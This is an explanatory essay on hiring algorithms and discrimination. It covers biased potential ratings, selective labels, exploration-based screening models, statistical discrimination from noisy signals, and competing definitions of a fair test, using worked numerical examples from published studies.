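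In *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Supervisors rated each person low, medium or high on past performance and, separately, on "potential", a forecast of future contribution. Women received higher performance ratings than men but were 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential and 13% less likely to be promoted. According to the *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women were promoted each year, and the difference in potential ratings explained 0.9 percentage points of that 1.6-point gap.

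Women did better at their next evaluation than men with the same ratings, although the forecasts implied they would do worse. This was true whether or not they had been promoted, and they were also less likely to leave. Among employees who only just won promotion, women also outperformed men. Supervisors nevertheless kept rating women's potential lower.

Inflated ratings are an unlikely explanation for women's later performance, at least in sales. Supervisors did rate that performance, but Benson and colleagues argue that inflating the ratings would not have raised morale because employees never saw them. For 1,062 sales workers, they also had sales figures, measured against centrally set targets. Women did better than men on both sales and performance ratings, but still got lower ratings for potential. *Data and Code for: “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) points to two causes.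 One is stereotyping, and the other is that supervisors used high potential ratings to keep employees who might leave, who were more often men.

A model trained to predict promotion at this chain would rank women too low. The potential ratings were biased but also useful. When Benson and colleagues simulated promotions that ignored them, the gap between men and women almost disappeared, but the people promoted performed less well. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings closed the gap and improved predicted performance.

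The retail chain's pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (2026) covers 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesale company, where men received slightly higher ratings for both performance and potential, and ratings were related to promotion similarly for both sexes. The two studies' results on potential are closer than they seem, because the retail chain's gap was only 0.08 of a point on a three-point scale. But women received the higher performance ratings at the retail chain, so a developer cannot use another firm's estimate of b.

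Pay can add further bias to any already in the ratings. *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers* (Castilla, 2008) found that a large service organisation paid women and minorities less than white men with the same evaluation scores.

Length of stay is easy to record, and it matters to employers because replacing people is expensive. It also carries some information about performance. At the retail chain, men with the lowest performance rating left at an annual rate of 64%, compared with 36% for women with the highest. But people also leave because they have better offers, so a model that predicts long stays may favour applicants with few alternatives. Fabris and colleagues note that a reliable commute affects job satisfaction, and that discrimination has shaped where people live. If unreliable commutes make some groups leave sooner, using length of stay as the label will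 penalise them however well they work.

### Does a model copy past bias?

A common claim, made on the labour law blog OnLabor, is that a system that learns from biased hiring decisions will produce the same pattern of bias. This is broadly right when the system is trained to predict those decisions. Training it to predict resemblance to current staff is much the same, since past recruiters chose the staff. At the retail chain, women were 56% of entry-level field workers but 14% of district managers, so a model of the typical district manager would mostly describe men. Models that pymetrics trained on clients' current employees have the same problem.

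The claim can fail when the label is how well the hired people performed. Rambachan and Roth's *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that a recruiter's prejudice can then make the model more favourable to the group the recruiter disliked. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants have identical CVs, and each group's true output is spread evenly between 30 and 50 loads a day. The recruiter judges each person's output correctly in interviews, but hires white applicants from 40 loads upwards and Black applicants only from 44. The 50 white applicants hired average 45 loads, and the 30 Black applicants hired average 47.

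| Label | White applicants | Black applicants | Whom the model favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of those hired | 45 | 47 | Black applicants |
| Hired or not | 50% | 30% | White applicants |
| Output, with rejected applicants counted as zero | 22.5 | 14.1 | White applicants |

Both groups actually average 40, so the model trained on hired workers' output is also wrong. It overestimates both groups because it has no outcomes for rejected applicants, and it overestimates Black applicants more. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that a firm earns more from this kind of model than from one that imitates past hiring decisions if the prejudice in those decisions is below a certain level, and less if it is above that level.

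The reversal depends on the recruiter having used accurate information that is missing from the data, here the interview. It also depends on the data including applicants' race or other features that predict it; otherwise the effect can be in either direction. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome is measured without bias. If supervisors in the example rated Black dispatchers three loads too low, the hired Black dispatchers would have a recorded average of 44, compared with 45 for the white ones, and the model would favour white applicants again.

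Many screening models use a label, such as whether an applicant passed the interview, that mixes a decision with an outcome. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models a recruiter who can interview only one of two candidates and tends to favour the conventional one. In the data, anyone who passes counts as a success and everyone else gets a zero, including those never interviewed.

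Suppose unconventional candidates would pass an interview 50% of the time and conventional ones 30%. If the recruiter is inconsistent enough to choose the unconventional candidate four times in ten, the recorded success rates are 0.4 × 50% = 20% and 0.6 × 30% = 18%, and a model trained on these records will rank unconventional candidates higher. If the recruiter chooses them only three times in ten, the rates are 15% and 21%, and the model will reproduce the recruiter's bias towards conventional candidates. In Cowgill's field experiment, a company trained a model to predict who would pass its interviews for software engineering jobs. Using the model led the company to hire more women, members of racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges.

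Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used a similar label but got a different result. They trained a model to predict which applicants to a Fortune 500 firm would be hired if interviewed. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the firm's recruiters chose to interview but only 4.2% of those the model selected, although the model selected more women. Rambachan and Roth's reversal depends on screeners having useful information that isn't in the data. Applicants who got past strict CV screeners did no better in interviews than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that this firm's screeners had no such information.

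The decision to hire someone after an interview still reflects only the interviewers' opinion. Li and colleagues also had later performance ratings and promotions for a small number of employees. Their model's scores were more positively correlated with these outcomes than were the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters.

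## What happens when rejected applicants have no record?

Li and colleagues had performance ratings only for people the firm had hired. Every employer's records have this gap, because an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. A model fitted to those records has few or no examples of the kinds of people the firm tended to reject, and nobody can use the records to check its predictions about them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

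*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist but are hidden from the decision-maker and outcomes that never occur. In hiring, the missing outcomes are mostly of the second kind. An applicant the haulage firm rejects may do well at a competitor, but will never dispatch a load for this firm. Researchers can correct for range restriction, which also arises because rejected applicants have no performance records, but no correction can supply results for a group that has no members on the staff.

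### How an early mistake lasts

Suppose a haulage firm hires 45 dispatchers a year and counts a hire as a success if they are meeting targets after twelve months. People who trained abroad succeed 70% of the time and people who trained at home 60%, but the firm doesn't know either figure. In the first year it hires five people who trained abroad, and only two succeed. With a true rate of 70%, a result at least that bad happens about one time in six. From then on, the firm's model picks from the group with the better record.

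| Year | Trained at home: hired | Successes so far | Trained abroad: hired | Successes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 5 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 2 | 45 | 51 of 85 (60%) | 0 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 3 | 45 | 78 of 130 (60%) | 0 | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The firm misses out on four or five successful dispatchers a year because of this mistake, and its data will not show the loss. If the developer checks the model against recent hires, its predictions will look accurate, because every recent hire trained at home.

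If all five had succeeded by luck, the firm would have hired many more people trained abroad, and their success rate would have fallen towards 70%. Further hiring therefore tends to correct an overestimate of a group, but an underestimate can persist because the firm stops hiring from that group. The same can happen with a recruiter who gives up on such applicants after a couple of bad experiences.

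Selective labels also limit what the firm can learn about fairness. It can compute selection rates and impact ratios without knowing how anyone performed. But it can't tell whether it turns away good applicants from one group more often than from another, because it doesn't know how many of the people it rejected would have done the job well. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that measuring this gap only among accepted people is misleading.

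### A model that explores

In a study published in its final form in 2026, Li and colleagues asked what would happen if a model sometimes chose applicants to learn about them. They had 88,666 applications to the Fortune 500 firm for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters reject 95% of applicants on the application alone, and 90% of interviews end without a hire.

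Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two models. Both models started from the records of 2,617 people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each then chose from the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019, taking as many people as the recruiters had interviewed.

The prediction-only model described earlier selects the applicants most likely to get and accept an offer if interviewed. It is modestly accurate. Given one interviewee the firm hired and one it did not, it ranks the hired one higher 64% of the time.

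The exploration model starts with the same kind of prediction and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + α × B, where B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and V is the sum of (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)ᵀ over everyone in the training data. B is large when an applicant differs from the average in ways that are rare in that data. The weight α is 1.96, which makes the score roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval for the applicant's true chance, so the method is called upper confidence bound.

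Suppose the only feature is whether an applicant has an employment gap, and the haulage firm has interviewed 2,500 people, of whom 100 (4%) had one. Then V = 2,500 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 96. Morgan, who has a gap, gets B = 0.96 / √96 = 0.098. Ellis, who has none, gets B = 0.04 / √96 = 0.004.

| | Predicted chance | Bonus (1.96 × B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Morgan | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

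The prediction-only model would interview Ellis, and the exploration model would interview Morgan. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the firm interviewed 300 more people with gaps and Morgan's predicted chance stayed at 0.20, Morgan's score would fall to 0.29 and Ellis would rank first. If those interviews went well, Morgan's predicted chance would rise.

The real model calculates the bonus from all its features together, so an applicant with an unusual degree or work history can also get one. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average.

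| | All applicants | Recruiters | Prediction-only model | Exploration model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 29% | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Asian | 58% | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hire rate among those selected | – | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Both models would have roughly tripled the recruiters' hire rate, but one would have increased the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees and the other would have reduced it. The exploration model would have chosen a group that was 14% Black or Hispanic, even without race, ethnicity and sex among its inputs.

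Li and colleagues also added a quota to the prediction-only model that made its choices match the make-up of the applicant pool. The estimated hire rate fell to about 10%. They think the quota was too rigid, because it forced the model to take about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch of 100, regardless of how many strong ones the batch contained. The exploration model could take several from one batch and none from the next.

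### Estimating interviews that never happened

The recruiters' 10% is an observed rate, but the other two rates are estimates because recruiters had rejected many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues handled the missing outcomes in three ways, each with its own assumptions.

The simplest approach was to look only at applicants who had been interviewed. The recruiters had not recorded scores, so the researchers built another model to imitate their choices, then had each model pick its top half of the interviewees. Among interviewees picked by either the prediction-only model or the imitation model but not both, the firm had hired 17% of the prediction-only model's picks and 7% of the imitation model's. The exploration model did about as well in the same comparison, at 17% to 6%.

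This comparison assumes that what holds among interviewees also holds among applicants who weren't interviewed, which may not be true. If recruiters were very good at removing hopeless applicants, their remaining preferences could look useless among the people they let through.

Reweighting extends the estimate to everyone the model chose. It lets each interviewee stand in for similar applicants who had no interview:

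estimated hire rate = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ / p(xᵢ).

N is the number of people the model chose, and the sum covers the ones recruiters also interviewed. Yᵢ is 1 if the firm hired person i and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) is the chance that recruiters would interview someone with features xᵢ.

Suppose a model chooses 100 people with conventional CVs and 100 with unconventional ones. Recruiters interviewed 50 of the conventional applicants, and the firm hired 10. They interviewed only five of the unconventional applicants, and the firm hired two. Each conventional interviewee counts twice and each unconventional one counts 20 times, so the estimated hiring rate is (10 × 2 + 2 × 20) / 200, or 30%. If one of the two unconventional hires had failed the interview, the estimate would have been 20%.

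Reweighting assumes that every kind of applicant the model chose had some chance of an interview. It also assumes that recruiters did not use information missing from the data to pick the better applicants from among those with the same recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs similar conditions to reach a single answer. When the human decision-maker saw information the algorithm lacks, the paper's method can give only a range.

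Both assumptions are plausible at this firm. Recruiters never met the applicants, and the hiring software had reduced each CV to a standard set of fields. Recruiters did see a few details that the models lacked, such as the name of a university where the models had only its rank. Every applicant the models chose had an estimated chance of an interview above zero.

The remaining approach relies on the firm's random assignment of applications to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot good applicants from details missing in the data, the strict ones should have sent better people to interview. As noted earlier, they did not, which supports the reweighting.

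Random assignment to recruiters also identifies borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of the borderline applicants the exploration model scored in its top half and 6.3% of those in its bottom half. The figures for the prediction-only model were 8.5% and 5.6%. This comparison assumes that a recruiter's leniency affects an applicant's result only through whether they get an interview, and that a lenient recruiter would grant an interview to anyone a strict one would.

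These differences are in the expected direction, but they are within the margin of error and far smaller than the gap between 10% and 27% or 32%. Borderline applicants aren't typical of all applicants, so the results don't contradict each other. Together, they are stronger evidence that the models would beat the recruiters than that the models would triple the hire rate. The effect on racial makeup is clearer for the prediction-only model. Of the borderline applicants it scored highly, 4.5% were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of those it scored low.

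### Hired is not the same as good at the job

All these results are about who gets hired, not how well the hires did their jobs. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings. The analysis of top ratings used 180 people, and the analysis of promotions used 233.

In those small samples, employees who scored highly on the model that imitated recruiters were less likely to get a top rating. Employees who scored highly on the exploration model were more likely to be promoted. The other links between these two models' scores and later performance were too weak to distinguish from zero.

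The study also provides little direct evidence of learning, which is the purpose of exploration. Neither model visibly improved over the 16 months, and by the end their estimated hire rates were almost identical. One reason is that the models could learn only from people recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploration model chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn from only those five. If those five were the best of the 50, its predictions for theatre graduates would become too optimistic.

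Li and colleagues ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved during 2018 until every one of them would have earned a job. At first, the exploration model chose more Black applicants because of their bonuses. Their results then raised its predictions for them, and by the end it chose almost nobody else. The prediction-only model responded much more slowly because it chose so few Black applicants for interviews that it had little data on their improvement. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell, the exploration model chose far fewer of its members. So exploration gives a group lasting access to interviews only if its members do well when chosen.

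### Inconsistent recruiters as an accidental experiment

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that inconsistent recruiters give a firm some exploration by accident. A recruiter's choices may vary with the weather, a sports result or mood, and different recruiters have different tastes. Some candidates from a disfavoured group therefore get through for reasons unrelated to their quality, and their results enter the data.

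In the earlier example of a recruiter choosing between two candidates, 50% of unconventional candidates would pass an interview but only 30% of conventional ones. Let q be the share of times the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate. A model that counts everyone without an interview as a failure will rank unconventional candidates higher if

q × 50% > (1 − q) × 30%,

which means q must be above 37.5%.

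| Recruiter picks the unconventional candidate | Recruiter's pass rate | Model always picks | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | Conventional | 30% |
| 3 times in 10 | 36% | Conventional | 30% |
| 4 times in 10 | 38% | Unconventional | 50% |

When the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate three times in ten, the model does worse than the recruiter because it copies the recruiter's bias but removes the inconsistency that sometimes gave the better candidate a chance.

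The larger a recruiter's mistake, the less inconsistent the recruiter has to be for the predictions to correct it. If the pass rates were 60% and 20%, the threshold would fall from 37.5% to 25%. Some bias remains in the predictions unless the recruiter chose at random. Even when the recruiter is inconsistent four times in ten, the predicted success rates are only two percentage points apart, while the true gap is 20 points.

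The theory also implies that a model learns least from the records of consistent recruiters, even though it can fit those records closely. Consistency and close fit are normally signs of good data, but here they are misleading. Cowgill suggests that experts' decisions may make poor training data for this reason, if experts are both more consistent than other people and biased.

The argument requires the inconsistency to be random, and it can fail if interviewers are biased. In the example, if interviewers wrongly failed more than 40% of the unconventional candidates who deserved to pass, the model would still favour conventional candidates even if the recruiter chose between candidates by coin toss.

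### A coin toss over rejected CVs

In a field experiment, Cowgill did not have to estimate the results of missing interviews, because the company held those interviews. The company, a large multinational, was hiring software engineers at one location. It had trained its model on several hundred thousand past applications, counting every applicant who got no offer as a failure.

The model scored about 40,000 new applicants over roughly a year and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, got a guaranteed interview, and the other half went through the usual review by recruiters. Neither the candidates nor their interviewers knew about the experiment.

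Under the usual review, about half of the applicants the model chose got an interview, a fifth withdrew, and recruiters rejected the remaining 30%, most often for lack of qualifications. The guaranteed interviews therefore show how that 30% would have done in interviews. Cowgill divides the extra offers in the guaranteed group by the extra interviews and gets a pass rate of 37%. That is about 11 extra offers for every 100 applicants guaranteed an interview.

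According to Cowgill, these candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the model and the recruiters chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. This measure is crude, but colleagues reviewed each contribution and the company did not reward people for the number of lines. Interviewers rated the model's extra candidates higher on cultural fit and leadership, but no differently on general aptitude.

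The experiment is good evidence that this company's recruiters were rejecting strong candidates, but weaker evidence for the theory about inconsistency. Cowgill reports that the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters seldom chose but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. However, the section on the role of noise is empty in the March 2020 draft, and Cowgill's CV (2026) does not list the paper among publications or work in progress. The experiment also has no outcomes for the large group of applicants whom both the model and the recruiters rejected, because nobody interviewed them.

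Using a model can also reduce the variation in recruiters' decisions that later models need. Recruiters who knew the algorithm had chosen a candidate agreed with it 85% of the time, leaving aside candidates who withdrew, compared with 60% for recruiters who did not know. If a firm retrains its model on decisions made with the model's advice, it will have fewer accidental experiments to learn from.

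### Who pays for exploration

Instead of relying on this accidental variation, a firm can explore deliberately, choosing applicants to learn what it doesn't know. This takes more interviews than prediction alone. At the estimated hire rates, the firm in Li and colleagues' study would need about 370 interviews to make 100 hires with the exploration model and about 313 with the prediction-only model. Recruiters would need 1,000, so a firm switching from recruiters to exploration would still save a lot of time.

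Applicants can lose out too. When the number of interviews is fixed, everyone chosen because their prediction is uncertain takes the place of someone with a better prediction, as Morgan did with Ellis. In the Fortune 500 study, the Asian share of interviewees fell from 57% to 43%. Asian applicants received smaller bonuses partly because many people in the data were Asian, which is hard to justify to an applicant who loses an interview because of it. Cowgill's company avoided this problem by adding interviews and making an offer to everyone who passed. It set the 10% threshold partly to keep the number of extra interviews manageable.

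The benefits come later and go mostly to other people. If Morgan does well, the firm's model improves and makes a better prediction for the next applicant with an employment gap. A large firm that hires for the same job every month can recover the cost. A firm that fills one dispatch post every three years probably can't, and it would have too little data to learn from. Li and colleagues found no reports of firms using this kind of algorithm in hiring. They add that the gains to any one firm may shrink if many firms adopt it and compete for the same overlooked candidates.

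Both studies explored by offering interviews, where a wrong guess wastes a few hours. But interviews only show who can pass an interview. To learn how the kinds of applicants it rejects would perform at work, a firm would have to hire some of them. A wrong guess could then cost the firm months of wages, and the new employee could lose a job they had left another one to take.

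## How does an imperfect measure create a gap between groups?

Li and colleagues' exploration model gave a bonus to applicants whose quality was harder to predict. An employer that only wants the best guess about each applicant does nearly the opposite, giving less weight to a high score when the score is unreliable. If scores are less reliable for one group, the employer will hire the two groups at different rates, even if both are equally productive and nobody is prejudiced.

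Economists call this statistical discrimination. An employer treats applicants differently because their group, or the amount of noise in their group's scores, changes the best prediction about them. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) contrasts this with discrimination that comes from disliking a group.

### A noisy score and the best guess

Edmund Phelps proposed the basic model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, worked out its consequences. The employer sees a signal

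s = Y + e,

where Y is true productivity and e is random error that averages zero. Both are normally distributed. The reliability of the signal is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in productivity:

γ = Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(e)).

The best estimate of an applicant's productivity is then

γs + (1 − γ)μ,

where μ is the average productivity of the applicant's group. If the signal is perfect, γ is 1 and the employer simply believes it. If the signal is pure noise, γ is 0 and everyone in the group gets the group's average. In between, the estimate shrinks towards that average.

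Suppose some of the haulage firm's applicants trained at home and others abroad. The two groups are equally productive, and Y has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each. The firm knows the local certificates and can phone local referees, so the noise has a variance of 1 for applicants who trained at home and 3 for those who trained abroad. The reliabilities are 1/2 and 1/4. A signal of 2 therefore gives an estimate of 1.0 for someone who trained at home and 0.5 for someone who trained abroad.

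If the firm hires everyone with an estimate above 1.0, it takes 7.9% of the home-trained applicants and 2.3% of those trained abroad. If it ignores the difference in noise and hires everyone with a signal above 2, it takes 7.9% of the home-trained applicants and 15.9% of those trained abroad. The extra noise spreads out the signals of the applicants trained abroad, so more of them land far above average by luck. Under this second rule, the hires trained abroad will average 0.76 in productivity, compared with 1.32 for the home-trained hires.

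The gap under correct shrinkage also grows as the firm becomes more selective. The impact ratio for applicants trained abroad is 0.66 with a cut-off of 0.5, 0.29 with a cut-off of 1.0, and 0.08 with a cut-off of 1.5. Fang and Moro describe a related result by Cornell and Welch, who proved that as the number of candidates per job rises, the chance that the group with better signals fills every job approaches one. Shrinkage pulls below-average signals up, so a firm that had to hire most of its applicants would favour those trained abroad.

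A hiring algorithm fitted to outcomes shrinks its predictions automatically. But for it to learn that one group's signals are less reliable, its data must include group membership or proxies for it. Without either, it applies the same γ and the same average to everyone, which leaves the order of the applicants unchanged. The firm then hires the same people as it would by ranking the raw signals.

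### When equal selection rates improve the hires

In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) studied employers who rank candidates by raw signals because they don't know that one group's signals are noisier or won't use group membership. They proved that, for these employers, requiring equal selection rates raises the average quality of the people selected. The proof assumes that both groups have the same normal distribution of quality, and it covers every overall selection rate except exactly 50%, where the requirement changes nothing.

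In the haulage example, suppose the two groups are equally large and the firm hires 11.9% of all applicants, the share who pass a raw cut-off of 2.

| Rule | Trained at home, hired | Trained abroad, hired | Average productivity of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank raw signals | 7.9% | 15.9% | 0.95 |
| Rank raw signals within the four-fifths rule | 10.5% | 13.2% | 0.99 |
| Equal selection rates | 11.9% | 11.9% | 1.01 |
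| Rank correctly shrunk estimates | 15.9% | 7.9% | 1.03 |

Ranking applicants by their raw signals selects too many people trained abroad. Each step away from that ranking replaces some applicants whose signals were high by luck with better candidates. Hiring both groups at equal rates goes only part of the way to the best choice, which is to hire twice as many home-trained applicants as applicants trained abroad. If the firm already shrinks its estimates correctly, switching to equal rates will slightly lower the quality of its hires.

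Emelianov and colleagues also tried the rule on the entrance exam results of 384,977 applicants to Indian colleges. They treated the real marks as true quality and added noise, more of it to the women's marks. Men had higher marks on average, which breaks the assumption of equal quality. When the women's marks were much noisier than the men's, selecting men and women at equal rates improved the average quality of those selected by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar, equal rates lowered it by about 2%.

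Many employers first draw up a shortlist and then learn more about the people on it. In a simulation where the employer hired 10% of applicants, shortlisting the same share of each group helped if the shortlist contained less than about 20% of applicants or more than half of them, and did slight harm in between. It could also leave the final hires less balanced than raw ranking would, because the second stage removes people in the noisier group who had looked good only by luck.

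These results treat the signals as fixed. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, point out that models of unequal noise leave out how candidates respond to the selection rule. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which candidates respond by choosing how much to invest in their skills before they apply. The best level of investment is proportional to the signal's reliability, γ, because an unreliable signal hides part of any improvement. With reliabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, people in the noisier group would invest half as much. Two groups that began with the same ability would then differ in actual productivity, and the difference would appear in the employer's records.

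### Does noise explain real gaps?

Aigner and Cain doubted that noise explains much of the gap in pay. If employers pay each worker the best estimate of their productivity, strong workers in the group with noisier scores earn too little and weak ones too much, and the errors cancel out across the group. An employer that disliked risk might pay that group less on average. But they thought risk aversion could hardly explain pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30% between people with the same schooling. Large firms can spread the risk over many workers, and a large pay penalty would give someone a reason to develop a better test.

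Their objection is weaker for hiring. A rejected applicant gets nothing, so overrating someone who will be rejected anyway does not make up for underrating someone who should have got the job. Aigner and Cain credit a version of this argument to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, but think it fits college admissions better than the labour market.

In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017, assigning names and qualifications at random. They model recruiters' subjective impressions as noisier for minority applicants, and tests and certificates as equally precise for everyone. The model predicts smaller gaps between groups in jobs where recruiters can rely on facts they can verify.

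Black men's callback rate, the share of applications that drew a positive response, was 5.1 percentage points below white men's in management jobs but only 1.7 points below in office and administrative support. Two of the randomly assigned credentials raised callbacks substantially: an internship involving sales and clients, and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs that left recruiters little discretion, these credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 and 3.7 points, respectively. Both estimates exceed the original gap of about two points, but they are imprecise. In jobs that relied on judgement, the credentials did not narrow the gap.

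The pattern fits the noise model, but it also fits other explanations. A recruiter who wrongly believes that a group is less productive on average will also correct that belief when the facts are clear, and a prejudiced recruiter can more easily act on the prejudice when there are no fixed criteria. The experiment shows that verifiable credentials can narrow a gap. It is weaker evidence for why they work in some jobs and not in others, because Braun and colleagues could not randomly assign the type of job.

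### When average scores differ

Groups can also differ in their average score. Sackett and colleagues collected standardised differences (d) between white and Black people's scores, alongside the validities discussed earlier. The last column below shows the impact ratio for Black applicants if the cut-off passes 10% of white applicants, assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

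| Measure | Validity | Black–white d | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive test | .31 | .79 | 0.19 |
| Work sample | .33 | .67 | 0.25 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | .54 | 0.34 |
| Years of experience | .07 | .49 | 0.38 |
| Scored biographical data | .38 | .33 | 0.54 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | .32 | 0.55 |
| Structured interview | .42 | .23 | 0.65 |
| Integrity test | .31 | .10 | 0.84 |

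Only integrity tests meet the four-fifths threshold at this cut-off. A lower cut-off raises the ratios. If half of white applicants passed, the ratio would be 0.82 for structured interviews and 0.43 for cognitive tests. Years of experience is a particularly poor measure because it barely predicts job performance and still produces a large gap.

Some of these differences come from applicants, while others come from current staff, mixed samples or samples that researchers could not classify, so small differences between rows don't mean much. The job knowledge figure comes from current employees because nobody had pooled applicant data. Range restriction probably makes differences smaller among staff than among applicants, so job knowledge tests may produce a larger gap in real hiring than the table implies.

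### From a score gap to a performance gap

If test scores and performance are both measured in standard deviations, the line that best predicts performance from scores has a slope equal to the test's validity, r. If the same line fits both groups, a gap of d in average scores goes with a gap of r × d in average performance. For cognitive tests, r is .31 and the score gap is .79, so the performance gap would be smaller, at .31 × .79, or .24.

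Hiring on the test therefore produces a much larger difference in selection rates than hiring on performance would. With a cut-off that passes 10% of white applicants, the test gives an impact ratio of 0.19. If the employer could observe performance and set an equally strict cut-off, the ratio would be about 0.63.

The same arithmetic gives a performance gap of 0.10 for structured interviews and 0.03 for years of experience. Any one job has only one true gap, so a single line cannot fit both groups for all these measures. McKay and McDaniel's corrected gap on objective measures was 0.27. If that is about right, a single line comes fairly close to fitting both groups for cognitive tests, while predictions from structured interviews alone would be about 0.17 too high for Black applicants relative to white ones.

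### Rival definitions of a fair test

In 1968, the psychologist T. Anne Cleary defined a test as fair if the same score predicts the same average performance in every group, and differential-prediction studies apply this definition. In 1971, Thorndike proposed that a test is fair if it selects people from each group in the same proportion as selecting on performance itself would. A cognitive test with the same prediction line for every group meets Cleary's definition but not Thorndike's, because it gives a ratio of 0.19, while selecting on performance itself would give 0.63.

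To meet Thorndike's definition, the employer would have to lower the cut-off for Black applicants by about 0.55 standard deviations. The last Black applicant hired would then be expected to perform 0.17 standard deviations worse than the last white applicant hired, which violates Cleary's definition. When the groups' average scores differ, a test can meet both definitions only if its validity is 1.

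Cleary's definition compares the performance of people with the same score. The result is different if we compare the scores of people who perform equally well. Suppose one white and one Black applicant would both perform one standard deviation above the white average. Under the common line, the white applicant has about a 15% chance of passing the test and the Black applicant about a 4% chance. The test doesn't underestimate Black applicants with a given score, but it rejects a larger share of good Black workers than of good white workers. Patty and Penn say that research on fair algorithms usually compares error rates across groups. The share of good workers a test rejects is one such rate.

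The choice between the definitions depends on who should bear the harm from an imprecise test. Under Cleary's definition, much of it falls on capable members of the lower-scoring group. Thorndike's shifts some of it to the employer, who makes slightly weaker hires, and to applicants from the other group who lose their places. A National Academies committee faced this choice in the 1980s with the General Aptitude Test Battery, and concluded that the test was not racially biased but still recommended adjusting scores by race, a practice US law has since forbidden. A more valid test reduces the conflict between the definitions without adjusting anyone's score.

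### A test that did not reduce minority hiring

The calculations so far compare hiring by a test with hiring by perfect knowledge of performance. But an employer that adopts a test already has another way of hiring, which may produce its own gap. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studies a US retail chain that introduced a test in 1,363 shops between June 1999 and June 2000. Before the test, applicants filled in a short paper form and shop managers interviewed those they liked.

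Under the new system, applicants spent about 20 minutes on a 100-item personality test that measured conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion. Managers still interviewed applicants, but they also saw each applicant's score, coloured green, yellow or red. The company strongly discouraged managers from hiring anyone in the red group, which was the bottom quarter, and fewer than 1% of hires came from that group.

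Shops adopted the test in different months, so Autor and Scarborough could compare changes in shops that had it with changes in shops that didn't have it yet. Their data covered 33,924 hires, 8,363 of whom had taken the test. People hired with the test stayed about 22 days longer on average, or about 12%. The published version, *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), reports an increase of 10% or more in mean and median length of stay.

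Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below. But the test changed each group's share of hires by less than half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. With the test, both Black and white hires stayed about 23 days longer on average. The estimate for Hispanic hires was 13 days, but the data were too noisy to show that their gain was smaller.

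Autor and Scarborough explain this with a version of the signal model. The employer starts with a belief about each group's average productivity, then adds a noisy signal from the interview and another from the test. The test's effect depends on whether a group's test results imply lower average productivity than the employer already assumed. If they don't, the test mainly helps the employer find the better applicants within each group.

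The table below uses their estimates of the noise to show the size of the effect. It assumes that the groups are equally large, the employer hires 9% of applicants, and Black applicants' true productivity is 0.19 lower on average. Productivity is in standard deviations of the test score.

| | Interview only | Interview and test |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants hired | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| Black applicants hired | 4.7% | 5.1% |
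| Average productivity of white hires | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Average productivity of Black hires | 0.52 | 0.60 |

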